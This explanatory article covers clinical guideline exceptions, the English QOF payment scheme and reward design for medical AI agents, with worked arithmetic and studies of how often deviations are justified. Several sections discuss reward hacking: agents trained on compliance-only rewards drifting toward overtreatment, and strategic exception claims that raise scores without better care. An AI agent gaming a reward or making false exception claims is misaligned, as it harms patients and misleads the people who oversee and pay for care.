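# Justified exceptions to clinical guidelines, and the misuse of exception claims by doctors and AI agents

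## What is an exception to a clinical guideline, and why does a reward scheme need one?

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to care for patients with a particular condition. Doctors use guidelines to decide on treatment, and health services use them to judge and pay doctors. Developers of medical AI have recently begun to use them to set training rewards. An exception leaves a patient out of the scoring when the doctor or AI system withholds a recommended treatment for a reason specific to the case.

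*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) gives the usual definition of a guideline: statements with recommendations "intended to optimize patient care", based on a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of benefits and harms. It says that strong recommendations should be worded so that others can evaluate compliance with them. It also finds that evidence on patients with several illnesses at once is usually absent. A recommendation therefore has to be precise enough to check, even though it rests mostly on studies of patients with less complicated conditions than many of the patients doctors treat.

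*Hypertension in adults* (2019), a guideline from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommends that people aged 80 or over with high blood pressure aim for a clinic reading below 150/90 mmHg. The higher number is the pressure as the heart contracts, and the lower is the pressure between beats. The recommendations are not mandatory, and doctors should use clinical judgement for people with frailty or several conditions. They should also check everyone aged 80 or over for a drop in pressure on standing and, if the drop is significant, aim for a target based on the standing reading.

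A quality indicator is a measure of care, usually the share of eligible patients who received a treatment or reached a target. In NICE's *Hypertension*, which specifies the indicator for patients aged 80 or over, the denominator is all patients of that age on a practice's hypertension register. The numerator is those whose last reading in the past 12 months was below 150/90 in clinic, or below 145/85 at home. The calculation includes neither the standing reading nor the clause on clinical judgement. A computer can count readings in a record, but it has no comparable way to count judgement. The specification lists no exclusions, though a note advises practices to consider exceptions when a patient declines or the target is not appropriate.

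### A patient for whom the target is wrong

In this invented example, an 84-year-old woman with mild frailty takes two drugs for her blood pressure. Her reading is 172/84 when she is sitting. After she has stood for a minute, it is 152/76, and she feels dizzy and reaches for the furniture. She has fallen twice this winter. Both readings are above the target. The drop of 20 mmHg in the higher number is also just enough to meet NICE's threshold for postural hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing.

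A third drug would probably bring her sitting blood pressure below 150, and she would then count as a success. It would also lower her standing blood pressure, which is already low enough to make her lose her balance. Tighter control would reduce her risk of stroke or heart attack over the coming years, but she could fall and break her hip next month. Her doctor reviews her medication, explains the trade-off to her and does not add the drug. This decision is a guideline deviation because it differs from what the guideline recommends. It is justified if it serves her better than compliance would, judged on what the doctor knew at the time. This example assumes that it does.

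Patients like her are not rare. The British Geriatrics Society (BGS, 2025) estimates that around 25% of people who are over 85 or live in residential care have postural hypotension, and warns that doctors who do not check for it risk accidentally overtreating patients.

AI systems can make the same mistake. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, took a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen ankles and an unsteady gait, who often did not take her medicines. They put it to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from guidelines and other authoritative documents. OpenEvidence proposed a higher dose of her diuretic and two additional drugs. The physician in the real case had recognised the swelling as a side effect of another of her medicines, replaced that medicine, cut the diuretic and added nothing else. This single case was chosen to make a point,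 and it concerns relying too heavily on guidelines when answering, not the effect of a reward in training. One would, however, expect a reward for following guidelines to encourage the same kind of error.

### From indicator to payment or training reward

An indicator becomes a payment once somebody attaches a price to the percentage. The English scheme for general practices does so with points, which convert to money. Under NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026), the blood pressure indicator for people of 80 and over carries 14 points and runs from a lower threshold of 40% to an upper one of 85%:

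points = (achievement − 40) / (85 − 40) × 14

A practice with 100 eligible patients, 70 of them at target, earns 9.33 points. If the 84-year-old takes the third drug and reaches the target, achievement rises to 71% and the practice earns 9.64 points, a gain of 0.31.

Training an AI system can create a similar incentive. A clinical decision agent is an AI system that recommends or makes clinical decisions, and whose developers train or score it with a reward. In reinforcement learning, the system produces many answers to a case, a grading procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The system therefore tends towards whatever behaviour scores well, without anyone having to tell it what that behaviour is.

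In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded models for following guidelines. They converted US guidelines into decision trees, then into small programs that take facts about a patient, such as age or kidney function, and return the recommended action. During reinforcement learning, a properly formatted answer earned 1 if it matched the program's output and 0 if it did not, so the reward measured only compliance. The full training raised the larger of their two models' average accuracy on four tests of clinical reasoning from 53.3% to 58.8%. But they discarded any recommendation that they could not express as a condition followed by an action. An exception with a written condition, such as an allergy, can pass that filter, while "use clinical judgement for people with frailty" probably cannot.

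Other designs combine compliance with other goals. The liver cancer model in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) earns part of its reward for ranking guideline-consistent treatments highly. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) rewards the correct final answer and adds a bonus for guideline-consistent reasoning only when the answer is correct, because a valid path through a guideline can still lead to a wrong answer. This does not help the 84-year-old much, because the training benchmark takes its cases from guideline decision trees.

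Many medical questions have no single correct answer that a program can check for. Developers grade answers to these questions with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a verifier, which is the model or person that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark from OpenAI, clinicians wrote the criteria and the language model GPT-4.1 was the verifier. A rubric could give credit for a well-judged departure from a guideline, but much of its content may repeat the guideline. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of the same kind, and traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or a similar authoritative document.

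Any of these rewards carries a risk of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Doctors can do it too. A practice that repeats a reading until one comes in under 150, and records only that one, improves its indicator without improving anyone's health.

### Four cases

Either following the guideline or departing from it can be right or wrong for the patient. A robust 81-year-old with a blood pressure reading of 168/92 provides a comparison with the 84-year-old. This patient stands up without trouble and would benefit from treatment.

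| Case | Example | What a pure compliance reward pays | Is the price right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right compliance | The 81-year-old gets the drug | Full reward | Yes |
| Wrong compliance | The 84-year-old gets a third drug | Full reward | No, too high |
| Right deviation | The 84-year-old gets no third drug | Nothing | No, too low |
| Wrong deviation | The 81-year-old gets no drug, for no good reason | Nothing | Yes |

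Both errors concern the same patient, so they compound: the reward pays for harming her and withholds payment for sparing her.

A compliance score that ignores exceptions can misrank doctors. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for 100 patients, of whom 90 would benefit and 10 would be harmed. A doctor who treats everyone scores 100% and harms ten people. A careful doctor who treats only the 90 who would benefit scores 90%. A careless doctor who overlooks ten of those 90 but treats everyone else, including the ten the drug harms, also scores 90%, despite serving twenty patients badly. The score ranks the doctor who treats everyone highest and the careful and careless doctors equally. Training an agent on the same score would push it towards treating everyone. How much this matters depends on how many patients resemble the 84-year-old and how badly compliance hurts them.

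### Exclusion, exception and oversight

The simplest fix is an exclusion, which removes a defined group of patients from the indicator without any judgement by the clinician. *Define the Denominator Exclusions*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of women who have had both breasts removed, whom a measure of screening mammography should leave out. In April 2026, NHS England excluded patients with moderate or severe frailty from the hypertension indicators. The 84-year-old has mild frailty, so the indicators still include her.

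Exclusions only work for circumstances that somebody foresaw and that are recorded in a standard code. But if the scheme widened them to cover everyone with mild frailty, or everyone who had ever fallen, it would stop rewarding good care for the many people in those groups who need treatment. CMS advises developers to limit exclusions to those that are absolutely necessary.

Another solution is to award full points below 100%. With full points at 85%, an English practice can leave 15 patients in 100 above target without losing points. Doctors then don't have to get every patient to target, but the allowance is the same for a practice with many frail patients as for one with few, and it applies whether patients are left above target through neglect or good judgement.

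An exception removes an otherwise eligible patient from an indicator, or from a penalty, for a reason specific to the case. According to *Denominator exception*, an entry on the eCQI Resource Center, the US government's site for electronic quality measures, an exception applies only when the patient has not met the numerator criteria, and it leaves room for clinicians to use judgement. The reason may be medical (the drug would make the patient fall), personal (the patient declines the drug) or a matter of the system (the service is not available). Somebody has to assert that reason, and this assertion is called an exception claim. The exception channel is the part of the scheme through which claims are made and take effect.

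The claim matters because the outcome alone doesn't show why a patient went untreated. If the doctor had forgotten about the 84-year-old's blood pressure, or had never learned the target, her record would show the same 172/84, and by luck she might be just as well off. This problem is common in research on guideline adherence. *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* (Bahns, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 reports and found that 21 classed practice only as adherent or non-adherent, although clinicians can deviate from a recommendation in different ways. A yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish a deliberate decision from an oversight or a gap in knowledge. To separate them, a scheme needs the reason the patient went untreated, which usually only the person or agent under assessment can give.

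### The dilemma

With an exception channel that accepts claims at face value, the careful and the careless doctor both score 90 out of 90. The careful doctor claims exceptions for the ten patients whom the drug would harm, and the careless doctor claims them for the ten overlooked patients. The careful doctor is no longer unfairly penalized, but the scores still don't distinguish the two. The careless doctor has engaged in strategic exclusion, which means claiming exceptions because they improve the score and not because the patients' cases warrant them.

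Claiming an exception can raise a practice's percentage but never lower it, because exceptions apply only to patients who have missed the target. In the English example, with 70 of 100 patients at target, one accepted claim changes the share from 70/100 to 70/99 and earns 0.22 points. In general, if N patients are eligible and a share p is already at target, bringing one more patient to target raises the share by 1/N, while excepting one raises it by p/(N − 1). A claim is therefore worth roughly p times as much as a successful treatment, here about 70%, and may require only an entry in the record.

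By the same figures, the channel does not fully protect the 84-year-old either. An honest exception for her earns 0.22 points and the harmful third drug earns 0.31, so the scheme still rewards the drug slightly more. A payer could close that gap by raising the reward for exceptions, but this would also raise the reward for every false claim. The US agency, CMS, appears aware of the problem. Its *Testing of Denominator and Numerator Exclusions and Denominator Exceptions* warns that a measure may need additional review if it allows exceptions for patient preference or individual clinical judgement. Her doctor relies on those grounds, which are the hardest for anyone else to check.

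Whoever designs a reward scheme for doctors or AI agents has to choose between two faults. A scheme with no exception channel rewards them for prescribing the drug a guideline recommends, even to a patient whom it causes to fall. If the scheme allows exceptions, it can reward them for claiming one when the patient is merely difficult to treat.

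## How often is it right to depart from a guideline?

How much each of these two faults matters depends on how many guideline deviations are justified. Researchers who judged deviations case by case have found anywhere from under a third to nearly all of them justified. Much of the difference comes from which deviations they examined. Reviewers accepted more than nine in ten of the exceptions that doctors had recorded, while researchers who looked at every patient who hadn't received the recommended treatment found far more mistakes.

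### Exceptions that doctors recorded

Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago ran the most direct test. They added a tool to the electronic health record that reminded doctors of 16 quality measures, covering heart disease, diabetes and preventive care. Doctors who did not follow a reminder could enter a medical reason or a patient's reason. Over seven months in 2008 they recorded 650 medical exceptions, and a panel of peers reviewed them. According to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), a summary of the study, doctors had used the tool without a medical reason in 36 cases. Of the other 614, the panel found 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

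That average depends heavily on the mix of conditions. More than half of the judged exceptions concerned preventive services, and the panel rejected only 2 of those 336. Based on the counts in Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, a news report on the study, the panel accepted about 87% of the rest, including only about four in five of those for diabetes. A clinic with more diabetes patients and less screening could therefore have had a lower average even if its doctors were equally careful.

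The 93.6% also covers fewer deviations than it may seem to. In 78 of the 650 entries, the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that triggered the reminder. If the doctor was right, the entry corrected the record and was not a deviation. The figure also leaves out patients who declined treatment, whose exceptions are among the hardest to check, because the panel judged only medical reasons.

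The panel also gave doctors feedback on exceptions it doubted. Doctors then changed the care of 8 of the 19 patients with inappropriate exceptions, and 2 of the 12 patients with uncertain exceptions on which the doctors received feedback. This suggests that at least some of the wrong claims were honest mistakes.

A larger study, part of a project called Cardio-HIT, used software to find exceptions in the records of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five practices in 2006 and 2007. It applied four measures, each recommending a drug. Among patients for whom a measure recommended a drug, 3.5% had an exception and did not get the drug. Reviewers read 538 randomly selected records and confirmed 92.6% of the exceptions the software had reported.

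This 92.6% is similar to Persell's figure but measures something narrower. The reviewers confirmed that the patients had exceptions, usually an allergy, an intolerance or a contraindication (a condition that makes a drug unsafe for a patient), but not that withholding the drug was the better choice. Clinicians in the same practices prescribed the recommended drug to many other patients with exceptions, and some of those clinicians may have been right to do so.

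The software also reported quality failures, meaning patients with neither the drug nor an exception. When reviewers checked 592 records, they found an unreported exception or a prescription for 74.6% of these patients. That figure is not the share of deviations that were justified, because it includes patients who were receiving the recommended drug all along but whose prescriptions the software had missed. It is therefore better evidence about the software than about doctors' judgement.

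### Deviations without a recorded reason

For *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, Fürthauer, Flamm and Sönnichsen (2013) spent a day in each of 58 general practices in and around Salzburg, Austria, and checked 501 patients against nine indicators for high blood pressure, diabetes and heart disease. Of 1,224 indicator results, 205 (16.8%) did not meet the guideline. The researchers asked the doctor and the patient separately for the reason. They concluded that in 126 of the 205 cases (61.5%), the doctor had wrongly thought the treatment was not indicated. Doctors attributed another 22 cases to side effects and 21 to patients not taking their medicines.

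This looks like the reverse of Persell's result partly because of how the cases were classified. When a doctor answered "not indicated", the researchers counted the case as a wrong judgement. The doctor of the 84-year-old with the dizzy spells might well have given that answer. Fürthauer and colleagues did not collect every contraindication, and they accept that some doctors may have deliberately decided against the guideline for a particular patient. Their 61.5% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of error. But even if half of those judgements were sound, about three in ten of all the shortfalls would still be mistakes.

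Doctors also deviate from guidelines on purpose, and Derk Arts and colleagues systematically reviewed the literature on their reasons. Arts's doctoral thesis, *Improving medical decision making* (2016), includes the review and describes these reasons as "sometimes valid" and as concerning patient preferences and contraindications. Konijnendijk, Boere-Boonekamp and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response*, cite the same review for the stronger statement that valid reasons often support deviations. A payer would want to know which word is right, since "often" is a reason to accept exception claims and "sometimes" is a reason to check them, but neither word gives a rate.

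In a later trial, *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) installed software in Dutch general practices that advised doctors on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. One group of doctors had to type a reason to decline the advice. The researchers planned to have peers judge these reasons, which could have shown how often the doctors were right to decline. They expected many of the reasons to be valid.

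Doctors mostly ignored the software. It displayed its notification 3,848 times, and they accepted or declined the advice 76 times. In the group that had to give reasons for declining, they declined five times. Four of the reasons concerned the software's failure to detect a drug the patient was already taking, or had nothing to do with the guideline, which left one usable reason. At the end of the trial, the treatment of roughly 365 of the 781 patients still did not follow the guideline. Some of those deviations may have been good decisions, but nobody had recorded the reasons for them.

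Even if most recorded exceptions are valid, most deviations may not be. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for 1,000 patients, and 200 of them do not get it. Doctors record exceptions for 40 of the 200, and reviewers accept 37 of those (92.5%) as valid. Doctors record no reason for the other 160. The table shows two possibilities for those patients.

| Group | Patients | Justified, if 15% of unexplained deviations are | Justified, if 75% of unexplained deviations are |
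|---|---|---|---|
| Exception recorded | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| No reason recorded | 160 | 24 | 120 |
| All deviations | 200 | 61 (30.5%) | 157 (78.5%) |

Most of the 40 recorded exceptions are valid in both scenarios, but most deviations overall are valid only if a high share of the 160 unexplained ones are valid. Someone would have to investigate those 160, because reviewing the recorded exceptions more carefully would not settle the question.

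### Overridden drug alerts

Drug safety alerts provide many more cases to judge. Prescribing software warns a doctor that a new drug may interact with another one or trigger an allergy, or that the dose may be too high. The doctor can override the warning, often by giving a reason. This is similar to departing from a clinical guideline, because the doctor is claiming that the general rule does not fit this patient, but many alerts are much cruder than guidelines.

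*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, more than 80% of overrides were judged appropriate in nearly all the studies that reported them separately. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Results for drug interaction alerts were far less consistent. The share of overrides judged appropriate was 0% in one intensive care study and 82% in another, and both studies were under way in the second half of 2016.

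*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors had received 24,849 drug interaction alerts over three years. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and considered 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Most of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to a higher risk of conditions such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. Because the sample included only the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, the 68.2% rate may not apply to doctors in general.

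The result was much worse for warnings about patients with weak kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) were appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily below the limit for the drug or was fluctuating around it. Both are good reasons to override a rule that uses a single test result.

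Reviewers within each study generally agreed with one another. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But each research team had first drawn up criteria for which reasons to accept, so high agreement shows that two people could apply the same criteria consistently, not that the criteria were correct or that another hospital would choose them. Poly and colleagues give "will monitor as recommended" as an example of an acceptable reason, although the patient benefits only if the doctor follows through.

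Even the number of overrides depends on how an override is defined. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the researchers noticed that many doctors cancelled a prescription after an alert and then entered it again. They counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Their earlier definition would have counted the doctor as having accepted the warning.

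### Which reasons count as justification?

Doctors give many reasons for deviating from guidelines, and several organisations have tried to classify them. National Academies guidance on guideline policy groups exceptions by clinical circumstances, patient preferences and features of the delivery system. AHRQ (2024), the US agency for healthcare quality research, published a taxonomy of reasons for overriding decision support, with a category for advice that does not apply to the patient. These lists help to record reasons, but a reason can fit a category without being a good one. The table below shows which reasons usually justify a deviation.

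| Reason | Does it justify the deviation? | Where people may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication, allergy or intolerance | Usually, if the entry is true and current | The patient may have tolerated the drug since |
| Another illness or frailty | Often | The size of the harm is uncertain, because few studies include such patients |
| Patient preference | Usually, if the patient understood the choice | The doctor may think the preference unreasonable |
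| Outdated or weak evidence | Sometimes | If the objection is right, it may apply to every patient |
| Service unavailable | No, though it may excuse the doctor | The patient still goes without useful care |
| Habit or ignorance of the guideline | No | The doctor may describe habit as clinical experience |

A competent patient can refuse a drug, and from the patient's point of view that refusal is usually final. The National Academies text describes much disagreement about what practitioners should do when they find a patient's preference unreasonable. Doctors and patients may also give different accounts of the same decision. In Salzburg, doctors attributed 22 deviations to side effects, but patients reported them in only 11. In 64.4% of the cases, the patient did not know why the treatment was missing. A doctor's statement that a patient declined is therefore weaker evidence than the patient's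 own explanation.

Sometimes a caregiver, rather than the patient, refuses a recommended step. Konijnendijk and colleagues studied how Dutch doctors and nurses responded to suspected child abuse. One recommended step was to ask other professionals involved with the family for information. If a professional skipped it because a caregiver did not approve, the researchers treated that as a valid reason and counted the case as compliant. The refusal may be a legitimate constraint on the professional, but it doesn't show that skipping the step served the child, because the caregiver might be the person suspected of abuse.

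Objections to the evidence are different because they often concern the guideline itself rather than the individual patient. Kolkhir, Pogorelov and colleagues (2018), in *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, surveyed doctors worldwide about guidelines for a form of long-lasting hives. Among the 339 who deviated from the guidelines or did not follow them, 29.8% said the recommended approach was too simple for the disease, and 8.2% said that revisions were too infrequent. If these doctors are right, the guideline should be revised, because making exceptions for one patient at a time would leave everyone else with the bad advice. Until it is revised, however, a doctor who follows it may harm their patient.

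In that survey, 43.9% of the 339 doctors said they relied more on their own clinical experience, which was the most common answer. They could know something the guideline lacks, or they could be reluctant to change. Doctors aged 40 or over were more likely to deviate than younger ones, which fits both explanations. Only 3.5% of the doctors invited to take part completed the survey, so the percentages are rough estimates at best.

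*Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* surveyed general practitioners in the Netherlands about 16 recommendations. On average, 29.7% of respondents named the patient's ability or behaviour as a barrier, 25.2% thought the recommendation did not apply to their patients, and 23.0% cited patient preferences. Fewer cited habit or lack of motivation (16.9%), lack of evidence (12.2%) or unfamiliarity with the guideline (9.0%). Because these are self-reports, doctors may name a patient's wishes more readily than their own habits, and they cannot easily report a recommendation they have forgotten.

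Health-system reasons should be considered separately because a payer may accept them even when the patient received worse care. In *Risk management of patients with atrial fibrillation*, general practitioners often said they had not followed stroke-prevention guidance because they considered the cardiologist responsible. That might be a fair reason not to blame the general practitioner, but it helps the patient only if the cardiologist acts.

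Israel has a formal process for deciding such cases. Since 2021, hospitals there have been able to ask the health ministry to exclude a patient from a quality indicator when circumstances beyond the hospital's control kept it from meeting the indicator, for example when the patient arrived too late for treatment. Awawdi, Maoz and colleagues (2026), in *From exception to insight*, interviewed ten of the hospital quality managers who submit these appeals. Only two could describe how the ministry reached its decisions. Experienced managers said they submitted more appeals than they used to and the ministry accepted a larger share of them. One thought she had probably missed acceptable cases early on because she lacked training. The acceptance rate therefore partly reflects how well managers have learned what the ministry will accept.

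### Why there is no single rate

The Salzburg data on metformin, a diabetes drug, show how much the share of justified deviations depends on which patients are counted. Of 174 patients with type 2 diabetes, 64 were not taking metformin. The researchers excluded 32 whose kidneys were too weak for the drug, 19 whose blood sugar was already on target and 5 with missing test results. They counted the remaining 8 as failures to follow the guideline. If they had instead included the 32 patients with weak kidneys as justified deviations, at least 32 of 40 deviations, or 80%, would have been justified.

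The rate of justified departures should also depend on the strength of the recommendation. If a treatment greatly benefits almost everyone who is eligible, few patients will be better off without it. Where the evidence is weak, a doctor has more room to disagree and a reviewer has less basis for calling the doctor wrong. *Healthcare providers’ adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* describes a setting where doctors routinely used software that applied the guidelines. Their remaining deviations were deliberate and occurred mainly where evidence was lacking, such as in decisions before surgery in elderly patients. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management*, a review on infections after surgery, identifies outdated guidelines and lack of detail as other reasons for intentional deviations.

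The share of doctors in the Dutch survey who cited preferences also varied, from 8.8% for one recommendation to 76.2% for another. An average across all 16 recommendations would help little in setting an expected exception rate for a particular drug.

Reviewers usually work from the record, where a plausible explanation can make a poor decision look like good judgement. Those who know what happened to the patient may also judge the decision by its outcome, which the doctor could not have known at the time.

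For these reasons, a low exception rate is not necessarily better than a high one. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, an account of work in Japan, describes high-quality care as care that "appropriately distinguishes exceptions from regular cases". A doctor can fail at this by claiming too many exceptions or by following the guideline for patients who should have been exceptions.

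### Would the figures survive payment?

Doctors in the two exception studies were not paid for claiming exceptions. The Cardio-HIT researchers listed the lack of financial incentives as a limitation, and Persell and colleagues warned that their findings could differ with such incentives. A Northwestern doctor who entered a false reason probably gained little more than not seeing a reminder. Under the English formula, by contrast, an accepted claim can earn a practice money. A rate of about 93% without payment is weak evidence about what doctors would claim if they had something to gain.

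In the earlier example, suppose a payer starts removing excepted patients from the score, and doctors respond by claiming exceptions for 100 of the 160 patients with no recorded reason. If 15% of the new claims are justified, valid exceptions rise from 37 of 40 to 52 of 140, so the valid share drops from 92.5% to about 37%, even though no patient's treatment has changed. If 75% are justified, the share drops only to 80%, and many of the new claims correct an unfair score. A payer who knew only that reviewers had accepted 37 of the original 40 could not tell which result to expect.

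## How does a working payment scheme handle exceptions?

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) has paid British general practices for meeting quality indicators since April 2004. It is voluntary and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a guide from the BMA, the doctors' union. Almost every practice in England takes part, with 6,145 (98.3%) included in the latest annual statistics, NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026).

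For most indicators, software reads the codes in patients' records and calculates each practice's score as of 31 March. The 2026/27 indicators total 582 points. Each point is worth £227.95, according to Pulse's *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* (2026), a news report for GPs. A practice with full marks would earn about £133,000 before adjustments for its number of patients and how common each condition is.

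The scheme's exception channel was called "exception reporting" until 1 April 2019. NHS England's *Technical annex* reproduces the contract text that replaced it with the "personalised care adjustment". The effect on the score stayed the same. A patient who has not received the care leaves the indicator's denominator but stays on the disease register, and the practice still has a duty of care. However, practices now have to distinguish between reasons for an exception and log the invitations they send.

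### The permitted reasons

NHS England allows six reasons in 2026/27. The software checks them in this order and assigns each patient to the first one that applies.

| Reason | What it requires | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Service unavailable | A specific code, after the practice has asked its local NHS commissioner about alternatives (three indicators only) | Depends on the indicator |
| 2. Clinically unsuitable | A code, with the reason in the record | Once for permanent reasons such as an allergy, otherwise yearly |
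| 3. Patient's choice | A recorded conversation in person, by phone or by video | Usually yearly |
| 4. No response to invitations | Two invitations at least seven days apart, or three for cervical screening | New invitations each year (longer for cervical screening) |
| 5. New patient, not yet measured | Registration or diagnosis in the last 3 months of the year | Automatic |
| 6. New patient, target not yet met | Registration or diagnosis in the last 9 months of the year | Automatic |

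The order of the reasons affects the statistics. For example, a patient who joined the practice in February and also declined treatment counts as having declined. The order doesn't affect the payment, because any one reason is enough to remove the patient from the calculation.

NHS England expects clinical unsuitability to be the main reason for exceptions. It covers allergies, side effects, end-of-life care, other illnesses that make treatment inappropriate, and patients who already take the highest dose they can tolerate. Practices cannot make blanket adjustments, such as excepting everyone under the care of a hospital consultant. A clinician must consider each patient individually and record "clear and auditable reasons" as a code or in free text.

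For the 84-year-old who gets dizzy when she stands, the doctor could use a general exception code for hypertension. Primary Care IT's *HYP010*, a software supplier's guide to the indicator for patients under 80, gives the code's wording as "Excepted from hypertension quality indicators - patient unsuitable". This leaves out her falls and her standing blood pressure, so her doctor should add them to the record. The payment software reads only the code. Commissioners, which pay the practices, can inspect a sample of records, but practices have to send supporting evidence only if a commissioner asks for it.

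Yearly renewal gives the doctor a reason to recheck whether the exception still applies. Under the rules for statins, which lower cholesterol, a lasting contraindication counts wherever it appears in the record, while a temporary one counts for 12 months. But a renewed code doesn't prove that anyone reconsidered the decision.

The fourth reason requires no judgement about whether the treatment suits the patient. Each invitation has to name the patient and say what it is for, so a notice in the waiting room does not count, but a text message can. If the practice knows the patient's preferred method of contact, it should use that for the first invitation. Primary Care IT explains that, for blood pressure, the reason also applies when a practice has found a high reading and then sent two invitations without recording a new reading. The practice can't force anyone to attend, but a patient who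 leaves the denominator this way may be someone the practice knows needs treatment.

### Why exceptions can only raise the score

NHS England's *Diabetes mellitus QOF Business Rules* (2024) show how the software sorts patients. One indicator for 2024/25 concerned HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. The target was 58 mmol/mol or less. The software processed each patient on the diabetes register as follows:

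1. If the patient's latest frailty code was moderate or severe, it excluded them.
2. If their latest HbA1c was on target and from the past 12 months, it counted them as a success.
3. If neither applied, it looked for an exception, such as maximum tolerated treatment, unsuitability, refusal, two unanswered invitations, or a recent diagnosis or registration.
4. It counted everyone left over as a failure.

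Because the software looks for successes before exceptions, an exception code has no effect on a patient who has reached the target. Exceptions therefore remove only failures. If n patients are eligible, s of them reach the target and e of the others have exceptions, then:

score = s / (n − e)

If 70 of a practice's 100 patients reach the target, it scores 70%. If it then claims exceptions for 10 of the other 30, its score rises to 70/90, or 77.8%, although nobody's care has changed. To get the same score through treatment, about eight more patients would have to reach the target. If the practice claimed exceptions for all 30, it would score 100%.

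This order rightly gives a practice credit when it succeeds with a difficult patient. But it also means a practice never loses points by claiming an exception early. Suppose a doctor enters exception codes for ten patients in May, and four of them unexpectedly reach the target by March, bringing the total to 74 out of 100. Those four count as successes and the other six leave the denominator, so the score is 74/94, or 78.7%. Without the codes it would have been 74%.

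Entering an exception code early could still harm the patient. NHS England warned in the same rules that, after a second invitation, clinical software might stop reminding staff that a review was due. It asked suppliers to keep the reminders on until the end of the year so that a doctor who happened to see the patient could still offer the care.

### What one more exception is worth

The table shows how much a practice with 100 eligible patients earns from a single exception on the blood pressure indicator for patients aged 80 or over. The practice earns the indicator's 14 points as its score rises from 40% to 85%. The amounts in pounds are before adjustments.

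| Patients at target | Score before | Score after one exception | Points gained | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.0% | 30.3% | 0 | £0 |
| 40 | 40.0% | 40.4% | 0.13 | £29 |
| 70 | 70.0% | 70.7% | 0.22 | £50 |
| 84 | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.26 | £60 |
| 85 | 85.0% | 85.9% | 0 | £0 |

The practice with 30 patients at target would need 26 exceptions to earn anything. The practice with 70 at target would gain 2.42 points, or about £552, from ten exceptions. It would reach full points with 18, gaining £1,064 in total, and a nineteenth would add nothing.

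Each exception also adds slightly more to the score than the one before, because the denominator shrinks each time. In the practice with 70 patients at target, the first exception adds 0.71 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.85. The incentive is therefore strongest just below the upper threshold. A practice that is unsure where it will finish in March may also want a few exceptions in reserve.

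A narrower gap between the thresholds makes each exception more valuable. The indicator for a first dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine awards up to 18 points as coverage rises from 86% to 96%. If 90 of 100 children have had the dose in time, one exception earns 1.64 points under the standard calculation, or about £373. That is more than seven times what an exception earns the practice with 70 blood pressure patients at target. NHS England does not accept the general unsuitability code for this indicator and relies on codes specific to vaccination.

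In 2025-26, 75.8% of practices earned more than 90% of the available points. Many were probably at or above the upper threshold on most indicators, where another exception would have earned no more points. But the points total does not show how many exceptions a practice used to earn it.

Some indicators reduce the need for exceptions by rewarding an alternative. In atrial fibrillation, the preferred drugs for preventing strokes are a newer group of anticoagulants. If these are unsuitable or the patient declines them, prescribing warfarin, an older anticoagulant, also counts as a success. The doctor then earns as much for this justified deviation as for following the guideline. This would not help the 84-year-old, because the right decision for her is to add no drug.

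Diabetes patients with moderate or severe frailty have their own HbA1c indicator, with a looser target of 75 mmol/mol. The stricter indicator excludes them, but the practice still has a reason to keep their blood sugar from rising too far. The blood pressure indicators have no second target for frail patients.

### What the published rates count

NHS England calculates the exception rate for an indicator as follows:

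exception rate = exceptions / (exceptions + denominator)

In 2025-26, the rate was highest for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, at 28.5%, and lowest for smoking, at 1.8%. Doctors judged the recommended care unsuitable for only some of the patients counted in these figures. The rate also includes patients who did not respond to invitations and those who had recently joined the practice or received the diagnosis.

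The software finds many of these cases by itself, using information already in the record, such as the date of diagnosis. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions* explains this to practices that entered very few exception codes and were surprised to see a high published rate.

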